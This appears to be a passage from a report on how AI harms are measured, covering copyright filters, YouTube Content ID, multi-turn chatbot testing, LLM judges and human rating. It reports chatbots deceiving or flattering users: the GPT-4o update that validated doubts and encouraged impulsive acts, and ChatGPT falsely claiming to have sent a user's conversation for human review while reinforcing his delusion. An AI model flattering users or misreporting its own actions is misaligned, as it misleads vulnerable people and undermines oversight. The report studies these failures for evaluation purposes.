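On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had originally complained about both training and outputs. *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

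The court therefore did not find that Stable Diffusion's pictures were lawful. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a later ruling on the court's order, the judge wanted the order to record that Getty had "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned" those claims, so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them.

The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court ruled that it was not, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

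Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model can be a copy, though they dealt with different models and different laws. Measuring the similarity of two pictures would not have answered that question. An extraction test like the one by Cooper and colleagues comes closest, but a judge would still have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work counts as a copy of it.

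An AI company can also lose a lawsuit over its training data when no one has complained about its product's output. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026, in a case brought by the information company Thomson Reuters, a US federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that fair use did not excuse an AI company's copying of protected material for its training data. Passing an output filter's checks would not have protected the developer from that claim.

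### Ownership, licences and exceptions

Even when a program finds a copy, it may lack the information to determine whether the copying is lawful. The retailer's chatbot may repeat a manufacturer's product description word for word because the manufacturer supplied it for that purpose, but the description doesn't include the contract that gives permission. A program could look up the licence if the retailer kept an accurate list, and an expiry date if somebody had worked it out.

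Copyright exceptions are harder to check automatically because they depend on the purpose and effect of the copying. US courts decide whether a use is fair partly by considering why someone copied the work, how much they took and whether the copy harms the market for the original. A parody has to resemble its target closely enough for people to recognize it. The same verse can be lawful in a review and unlawful on a greeting card, even though a fingerprint check would match both.

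YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders. For music, it looks first for a matching recording and then, if it finds none, for a matching melody. The rights holder chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, track them or take their advertising revenue.

For the preliminary draft *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading thousands of private videos with blank screens and known music. One group contained 30-second clips of protected recordings. The other contained recordings of old classical works under a Creative Commons licence. YouTube's rules bar anyone from claiming such recordings through Content ID.

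| Music in the video | Videos | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected recordings | 4,000 | 2,186 (55%) | 1,814 (45%) |
| Recordings that nobody may claim | 790 | 359 (45%) | 431 (55%) |

When Content ID claimed a protected recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time, so its music matching works well. But it was only slightly more likely to claim protected music than music that nobody may claim.

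The 45% of protected recordings without a claim are not all matching failures. Some owners have never supplied a reference file, and others may choose not to enforce their rights. In the classical group, 93% of the claims named the right composition, but every claim named the wrong recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of Bach as a 2010 recording by someone else. Both groups' uploads date from late 2023, and YouTube may have improved the system since. The researchers also did not test fair use, so their results leave out one of the hardest kinds of mistake.

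YouTube doesn't require rights holders to enter the date when a copyright expires. To see whether this matters, Arnórsson and colleagues used 630 compositions that were still protected in the EU, some of which had lost protection in the US. For instance, Shostakovich's First Symphony is free to use in the US, while his Fifth is still protected there. Of the claims on works no longer protected in the US, 49% still applied there, compared with 62% of the claims on works that were still protected. The difference shrank to between six and ten percentage points when the researchers compared works by the same composer. Rights holders seem to choose the countries where their claims apply for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each work.

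Some of the information may be deliberately false. One claimant appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the unclaimable classical music. Claims by this entity and its affiliates named the wrong composers, and one attributed a piece by Haydn to Bartók, who was born 72 years after Haydn died. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright. Better fingerprinting would not prevent this, because the music is matched correctly to a database entry that contains false information.

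### Filters as a first screen

Developers have good reasons to use filters despite these errors. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, too much for people to listen to. Matching is cheap, and it works best on long exact copies, which are among the easiest for a rights holder to prove in court. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says developers may need measures such as filters, licences and retraining to comply with the judgment. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini replies that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* interprets this as a signal to prevent systems from reproducing news articles.

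Stability's experience shows that even a simple block can have legal value. But users can still try other wordings when particular prompts are blocked, and blocking prompts does nothing about copies nobody has noticed yet.

Rights holders complain mainly about copies that go undetected, and small rights holders have the most reason to. In the YouTube test, Content ID claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major record companies and 57% of those from independent labels. The gap was largest for obscure recordings. Only 7,626 organisations have direct access to Content ID, so independent artists often have to pay an intermediary a fee or a share of their revenue to use it.

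YouTube limits access to some copyright tools because a false claimant could take other people's income on a large scale. Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 says attempted abuse was ten times as common through the public removal form as through restricted removal tools. Wider access would probably reduce missed copies but increase false claims. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest giving smaller rights holders more access to matching and reporting tools, and requiring stronger proof of ownership from anyone who wants to block a video or take its revenue.

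Users complain mainly about false copyright claims. YouTube reported about 2.5 billion copyright claims for 2025, a figure Arnórsson and colleagues cite. Users disputed 0.51% of them, or roughly 12.8 million, and won 67% of those disputes, or roughly 8.5 million.

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a post about earlier data, highlights the low rate of disputes. That rate is not an error rate, because many users may not notice a claim, care about it or dare to challenge it. Challenging a claim is risky because if a user appeals and the rights holder responds with a successful removal request, YouTube deletes the video and puts a strike against the channel. The 67% of disputes that users win is not a clean measure of mistakes, since users also win when a claimant lets the 30-day deadline pass. In a small study of 29 claims that Arnórsson and colleagues cite,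 claimants approved eight disputes and let 21 expire. The 45% false-claim rate for free classical music does not apply to YouTube as a whole, because the researchers measured it only on recordings of old classical works.

Copyright claims made by people aren't clearly more accurate than automated ones. In 2024, YouTube users disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may handle harder cases.

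The EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that YouTube's Content ID restricts fair use and that laws requiring filters would make the damage worse. Outsiders have trouble measuring that damage. *This Video is Unavailable* tracked removals of 1,839 music parodies on YouTube, but found that opaque automated systems made rights holders' behaviour difficult to study. Some creators publish videos about claims they consider wrong. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes this as one of the main ways to challenge a platform's power.

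Other creators avoid the filter by changing their work first. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their content before posting it. They feared penalties and felt unable to use the appeal process. YouTube's figures cover claims and disputes, so they don't include parodies that creators decide not to upload.

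## Harms that show only across a conversation or in use

YouTube's Content ID checks one upload at a time, and most LLM judges grade one reply at a time. This works if the whole problem is in that upload or reply. But suppose a customer tells the retailer's chatbot that a television she bought 25 days ago is too big for her living room, and the chatbot suggests a wall bracket. A few messages later she asks how to return the television, and the chatbot gives her the correct address and a courier's name. Each reply is accurate, but she pays to ship a television that the retailer won't accept because its return limit is 21 days. A judge can find the mistake only by comparing the last reply with her first message.

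Repeated use can also make harmless replies harmful. One "I missed you" from a chatbot is friendly, but a lonely teenager who reads it every night for six months may stop seeing his friends, even though no single message breaks a content policy.

### How conversations get worse

Sycophancy tends to appear late in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) tests for it in conversations with five user messages. Only 6% of the failures, and 1% of the most severe ones, were in the chatbot's first reply, compared with the 20% expected if failures were spread evenly. A test that stopped after one reply would therefore have missed nearly all of them. The test conversations add pressure and flattery as they go on, and an LLM judge identified the failures, so these figures don't show how often ordinary chats go wrong.

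The same thing happens in real chats. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which the first reply was acceptable but a later one broke one of the benchmark's requirements. It also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do 39% worse on tasks, on average, when users give the instructions over several messages, as customers often do when explaining a problem.

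A chatbot's safety can also depend on how the user reacts. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. The study used 983 variants of 106 starting scenarios to change the teenager's responses while keeping the situation the same. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this rise when they had no special instructions about teenage users. An auditing agent that adapts to each reply can apply this kind of pressure, unlike a fixed list of questions.

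Testers who grade whole conversations still have to decide how to count harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted harmful passages in crisis conversations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each produced at least one in almost half of their conversations. They averaged 2.1 and 1.4 per conversation, compared with between 12 and 17 for companion apps such as Replika. A test that fails any conversation with even one harmful passage would treat an isolated misjudgement like sustained harm. Some chatbots also recognised the crisis and responded warmly, then gave harmful replies, so a judge that rewards empathy could pass them.

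### A quality gate at an ordering service

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated check with human review of an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions in English or Mandarin, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. The service is live, but a program generated the test conversations, most of which had five to nine customer messages.

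An LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate program, the gate, produced the official verdict. People then read the transcripts and the agent's actions. They counted a problem as recurring only if it appeared in several conversations.

In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated check caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate passed every conversation. With so few cases, the true catch rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 6% to 55% for the first batch and 0% to 14% for the second. The paper credits the gate with the two catches, but they more likely came from the judge's log of low scores, because the first batch appears to be the opening 31 conversations of the second, and the gate passed all of those.

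In one test conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, then said they had just realised they were allergic to dairy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy and warn the customer before placing the order. A polite confirmation is dangerous only because of the allergy and the dairy already in the cart, so it looks fine by itself. The judge classified the case as "brand voice", and the gate passed it.

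The judge had no better category to choose. Across all batches, the reviewers found 30 recurring problems, half of which matched nothing in the rubric.

| Kind of problem | Recurring problems | Category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer means | 8 | None |
| Product knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by "intent" |
| Tone and style | 7 | "Brand voice" |
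| Broken safeguards, such as order confirmation | 3 | None |
| Failure to recover after a problem | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

The judge did worst when it needed the whole conversation, and better when it needed only one reply, for example to recognise an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. One customer asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine, then wrote "just confirm my order". To judge the agent's response, a reader has to know which order the customer meant.

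Even so, the judge's notes often described such problems. In 220 conversations it left 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart, and the judge filed all but one of those under "brand voice". None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the gate did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

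Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, connecting the gate to the judge, and showing the judge the cart before and after each message. They have not tested these changes, and connecting the gate to the judge could cause many good conversations to be rejected if the gate acted on every note the judge left. The judge left notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people independently read a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. If that sample is typical, many of the notes were false alarms.

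The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one service with one judge and one rubric, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects. The test program also over-represented complicated situations, such as cancellations and large groups, so the check would probably catch a larger share of problems in ordinary orders. The researchers work at Lumivate, a company with a stake in how such agents are tested. They had access to the service's code and logs, which outsiders rarely get, but their team also decided what counted as a defect. The disconnected gate is the firmest finding, because it depends on the code and logs rather than on anyone's judgement of a conversation.

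### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Some people had warned of problems with the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to its metrics. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

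OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small share of real users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, thought the update's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI went with the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

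User approval contributed to the sycophancy and was also part of the test. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model with this fault will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users like it. Thumbs-up ratings record how users felt about a reply, but not what they later did because of it, such as quitting a job.

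Grading single replies was part of the problem, but OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. A month earlier, it had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with the MIT Media Lab, but it had not yet made its work on emotional reliance part of the launch process. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that the company should have had sycophancy tests and asks what they would have shown.

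OpenAI has not published the test scores or said how many experts had doubts, so outsiders cannot tell how clear the warning was. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good and the evidence is people's impressions.

### Conversations that show distress or reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress or unhealthy attachment, along with test results for an updated GPT-5. The automated scores measure the share of replies in difficult test conversations that complied with OpenAI's guidelines.

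| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Automated score, August to October version | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

Signs of emotional reliance appear in three of every 10,000 messages, but 15 of every 10,000 users show them in a week. A company that reported only the share of messages would make the problem look much smaller.

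The automated tests also show a larger improvement than the clinicians found. In the psychosis and mania tests, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89% in less than two months. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI says handled mental health emergencies worse than GPT-5, so they should have found an even larger drop, but they found a drop of 39%. The two groups of test conversations differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of error. The gap may also exist because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to score it. The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard too, since they disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies.

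OpenAI chose the suicide and self-harm test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, apparently by treating the 91% score on those conversations as a rate for normal use.

OpenAI has since announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers warning signs that are spread across separate chats. Someone might say on Monday that they want to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question about the colleague's routine. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of serious warning signs, which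 ChatGPT can use in later chats.

In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe responses across several chats improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries that ChatGPT uses in later conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could affect how ChatGPT treats someone.

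### Detecting a problem and acting on it

At the ordering service, the judge's notes described problems, but the gate didn't use them. Companies can make the same mistake with real users by failing to act on problems they have already found, and better detectors won't fix that.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes both kinds of failure. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT showed content that the system should have blocked. In other cases, ChatGPT pointed a user to a suicide hotline, but after many more messages gave an answer that broke its safety rules. A test that stopped at the hotline referral would have missed the later failure.

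Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and OpenAI failed to act. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. This does not prove that OpenAI was running those tools on Brooks's chats at the time, but Brooks also reported the problem himself. ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, the replies included advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and a general message about hallucination.

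Understaffing may be part of the problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

OpenAI's system and trained reviewers can alert a parent when a teenager shows signs of serious self-harm. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that these alerts failed. A missing alert could mean that the software did not detect the danger or that nobody passed on the warning in time, and the two faults need different repairs. Common Sense Media had already pointed out, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that outsiders did not know how often the system fails to send alerts or how long they take to arrive. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable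 risk* that the group later tested the product and found failures in five areas.

Several families have sued over deaths and other harms. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. By February 2026, a court had combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in California. These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts. Courts may obtain evidence that no benchmark provides, such as what a company's systems flagged and how its staff responded.

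### What users report and what tests measure

Some harms in incident reports involve much more than a bad reply. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI by the main failure in each.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
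| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or another technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

At a school near Baltimore, software mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A benchmark would count one false alarm, but the harm came from a procedure that sent police without anyone checking the image. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a test of how it treats its users would not have protected them. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long exchange like that can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

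The researchers conclude that tests of models cannot by themselves anticipate the harms most often reported for children. That is probably right, but the 59% overstates how much testing would miss. For example, the first row of the table includes Snap's chatbot, which discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester with a teenager's account could have found that problem before launch. The researchers did not test any of the systems themselves, and the people who classified the failures agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67).

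Users' complaints include harms that testers may not think of. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 18 months of Reddit posts about AI into categories, including bias, false information, privacy, and grief after a company discontinues an AI companion. No judge would find this grief in a chatbot's replies, because the company causes it by switching the chatbot off. Many of the posts were routine usability complaints, which someone still has to separate from serious problems.

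Complaints are good evidence of what users experienced, but they are less reliable for establishing what the software did. The Replika reviews studied in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describe unwanted sexual messages and a chatbot that claimed to watch users through the camera. Some reviewers also wrongly believed that real people were posing as the chatbot. Transcripts can settle what the software did, as Brooks's did when Adler checked it to see what ChatGPT had promised.

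Reports are also poor evidence of how common a harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 95 first-hand accounts of mental health harm and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Many described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to confirm them, and intensive use. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, so the sample can't be used to estimate a rate. The accounts also cannot show whether the chatbot caused the delusions or made existing ones worse. Testers could still build long conversations around the patterns in these accounts.

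*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. The totals alone don't show whether the increase reflects more harm, more people using AI or more journalists writing about it.

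### Harms that people cannot report

People complain about harms they notice. If the retailer's chatbot promises a 60-day refund, the customer finds out when the shop refuses to pay. If the chatbot wrongly gives the limit as 14 days, a customer on day 18 may keep the television. She has lost the same money but doesn't know it, so she has no reason to complain. A company that relied on complaints would fix the first error without learning about the second.

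Rejected job applicants are often in the same position. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know that AI is affecting them or their rights, and that gaps in regulation leave some of them without redress.

Brooks complained only after he stopped believing what ChatGPT had told him. A user who still believes a chatbot may think it is helping and so not complain. Public databases also favour sudden, visible events that interest journalists or lawyers. Among the incidents involving children, sexualised images were the largest category, with 316 cases. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that such images outweigh slower harms such as emotional dependence, which develop in private and seldom produce a single event to report.

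### Monitoring real use

Automated monitoring can find some harms that users don't report. A program can scan millions of real conversations and follow a conversation for longer than most tests do. Monitoring can also reveal problems soon after a launch. For example, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after watching early use and internal signals for two days.

Monitoring seriously harms users' privacy, and false alarms make the harm worse. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot each week and 0.15% of them (1.2 million) show explicit signs of planning suicide. A detector with 90% recall and 99% specificity would find 1.08 million of them but would also flag about 8 million other people. If staff opened every flagged account, they would read the private chats of about seven people who had shown no such signs for every one who had. One former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter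 that the work felt like reading people's diaries. People who know that strangers may read their chats may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would hide the signs the monitoring is meant to find.

Companies can limit the intrusion. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents cannot see their teenager's chats by default, and an alert contains only what they or emergency responders need to protect the child. In August 2025, the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer imminent threats to other people. Each limit reduces protection. For example, if a summary expired after a month, the company could not use it to connect two warning signs that appeared six weeks apart.

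Even complete monitoring of chats would miss what happens afterwards. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to ChatGPT cut undesirable replies in real conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of distress. That estimate does not show whether fewer people came to harm.

The retailer has an easier task because its records show what happened next. A program could compare each refund the chatbot promised with the retailer's later decision, and staff would need to read only the conversations where the two differ. This would find the customer who was promised 60 days. To find the one who gave up on day 18, the program would also have to compare every time limit the chatbot states with the retailer's policy.

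## Human labels as the yardstick and as a correction

The retailer can compare a refund promise with its own records. It has no record of whether a reply insulted a customer or gave dangerous advice, so a person has to read the reply and label it. Testers use these labels to measure how often a detector is wrong and to correct its count of harmful replies. Both uses treat the human labels as the truth, so the results depend heavily on who the raters are.

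### Whose judgement counts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of how Americans rate offensive language. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English and five contained swearing. In the second, which was closer to how companies collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

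Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts in the first study. Raters who more strongly denied racial inequality or resented minorities found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative raters (−0.37). Black raters scored the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters 3.59.

White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, though the researchers had expected white raters to find them more offensive. In the second study, conservative raters scored such posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. A company could therefore match its raters to its customers by race and still have a panel whose beliefs are very different from its customers'.

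A detector may reflect some raters' views more than others'. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot. They also asked raters for their own opinions, and raters who have to follow a detailed definition may disagree less.

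People also disagree about whether chatbot replies are safe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of chatbot conversations that a large, diverse group of people had rated for safety. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the US and India. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, reports an average of 72 answers per question. In one conversation, a person says they are fine and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason. Some people might find the reply considerate, and others cold towards someone who could be in trouble.

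*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20 between raters on DICES-350, another part of the collection. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that DICES treats such disagreement as diversity rather than bias. That makes sense for a question about offence, but much less for one about the correct dose of a medicine.

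The right raters depend on the rule. The shop's returns manager can best judge a refund promise, and a pharmacist can best judge a dose. The people a slur targets have a strong claim to judge it, which is why Chance and Chang used labels from community members. A company should choose its raters before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick the panel that passes its chatbot.

### What a majority vote keeps and discards

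Testers often collect several labels for each reply and keep the majority label. This works well against careless mistakes. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a rater recognises all of them but also labels 1% of the acceptable replies harmful. That rater would label about 2% of all replies harmful, twice the true figure. If three such raters label every reply and make their mistakes independently, the majority label is "harmful" for about 1.03% of replies.

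Majority voting does damage when raters have good reasons to disagree. Suppose a joke insults a group that makes up 10% of the raters, and only members of that group recognise the insult. If three randomly chosen raters label the joke, group members will be the majority less than 3% of the time. The rest of the time, the joke gets the same label as a reply that nobody objected to. Adding raters makes this worse, because a larger random panel is even less likely to have a majority from the group. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that when raters label hate speech, the person who notices the offence is often a lone rater from an underrepresented group.

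Raters can also disagree because a rule is vague. If the chatbot says a customer has "about three weeks" to return a television, one rater may accept this as a fair description of a 21-day limit and another may reject it as imprecise. The retailer can settle this by adding a sentence to its policy. The lawyers who rated documents for *AIReg-Bench* had no similar clarification to rely on, because no court had yet interpreted the AI Act.

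Testers can find out why raters disagree. If they show raters some replies twice, a careless rater will often label the same reply differently. If they ask for a short reason with each label, they can see where raters interpret the rule differently, then rewrite the rule and try again. If raters still disagree after that, and the disagreement differs between groups, it is probably real. The tester should then report how many replies each group considers harmful, as well as the overall figure.

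### When a model may replace a rater

People also tire, misread instructions and cost a lot. At one reply a minute, a person would need about 42 40-hour weeks to read 100,000 replies. Human ratings are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relied on expert evaluators, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. A language model therefore doesn't need to be perfect to be a reasonable substitute for a human rater.

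Calderon and colleagues propose a test for deciding when it is good enough. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 cases. The tester then follows these steps:

1. Set aside one person's labels.
2. For each case, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share in which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
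4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a model and an expert are compared on 100 cases. The model agrees better with the other raters in 12, the expert agrees better in 18, and they tie in 70. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 82% and the expert's is 88%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 68%, which it does easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 78%, and 100 cases are too few to show that it does.

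A model can therefore pass even though it is slightly worse than the person it replaces. That may be acceptable for sorting delivery complaints but not for recognising suicidal customers. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that the tester can justify, and they list the consequences of a mistake as one possible reason.

The test was tried on ten data sets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within data sets. When the models rated emotional support for queer young people, all of them passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities. The retailer should therefore test a model separately on each rule.

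The original test requires the same people to label every case, which is impractical in large projects. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their program repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label and measures how the agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. They tested 18 models, most of them newer, on 20 data sets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. No model passed on a large hate-speech data set with the standard prompt.

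On DICES-350, four models passed when the program drew labels from all the raters. The researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed in every group, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. A failure means only that the data did not show the model to be good enough, so chance may have played a part. But a company that looked only at the combined result would have had no reason to investigate how the models did among Latinx raters.

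The test is easier to pass when the human raters agree less with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the raters' alpha, a measure of agreement, was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2, which DICES-350 barely reaches. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters, such as missing the same slang.

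### Correcting the machine's count

A detector that passes can still give a wrong total, because its mistakes may mostly go in one direction. Testers can correct the total with a calibration sample, a set of cases that both people and the detector have labelled.

In the earlier example of 100,000 replies, 1% of them harmful, a detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity flagged 5.85%. That rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

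flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For this chatbot, that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1.0%. Medical researchers use this calculation, the Rogan–Gladen formula, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

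When harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the formula's result a lot. If the specificity is really 94.5%, the estimated share of harmful replies falls from 1.0% to 0.4%. At 94%, it falls to −0.2%, which is impossible. Most of the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the estimated number of false alarms can be as large as the total number of harmful replies. If 30% of the replies were harmful, the same half-point error would change the estimate only from 30% to 29.6%.

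To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, the tester would need human labels for about 7,300 acceptable replies. But if people labelled that many randomly chosen replies, their labels alone would give the harmful rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the tester wouldn't need the detector.

### Adding the human-measured error

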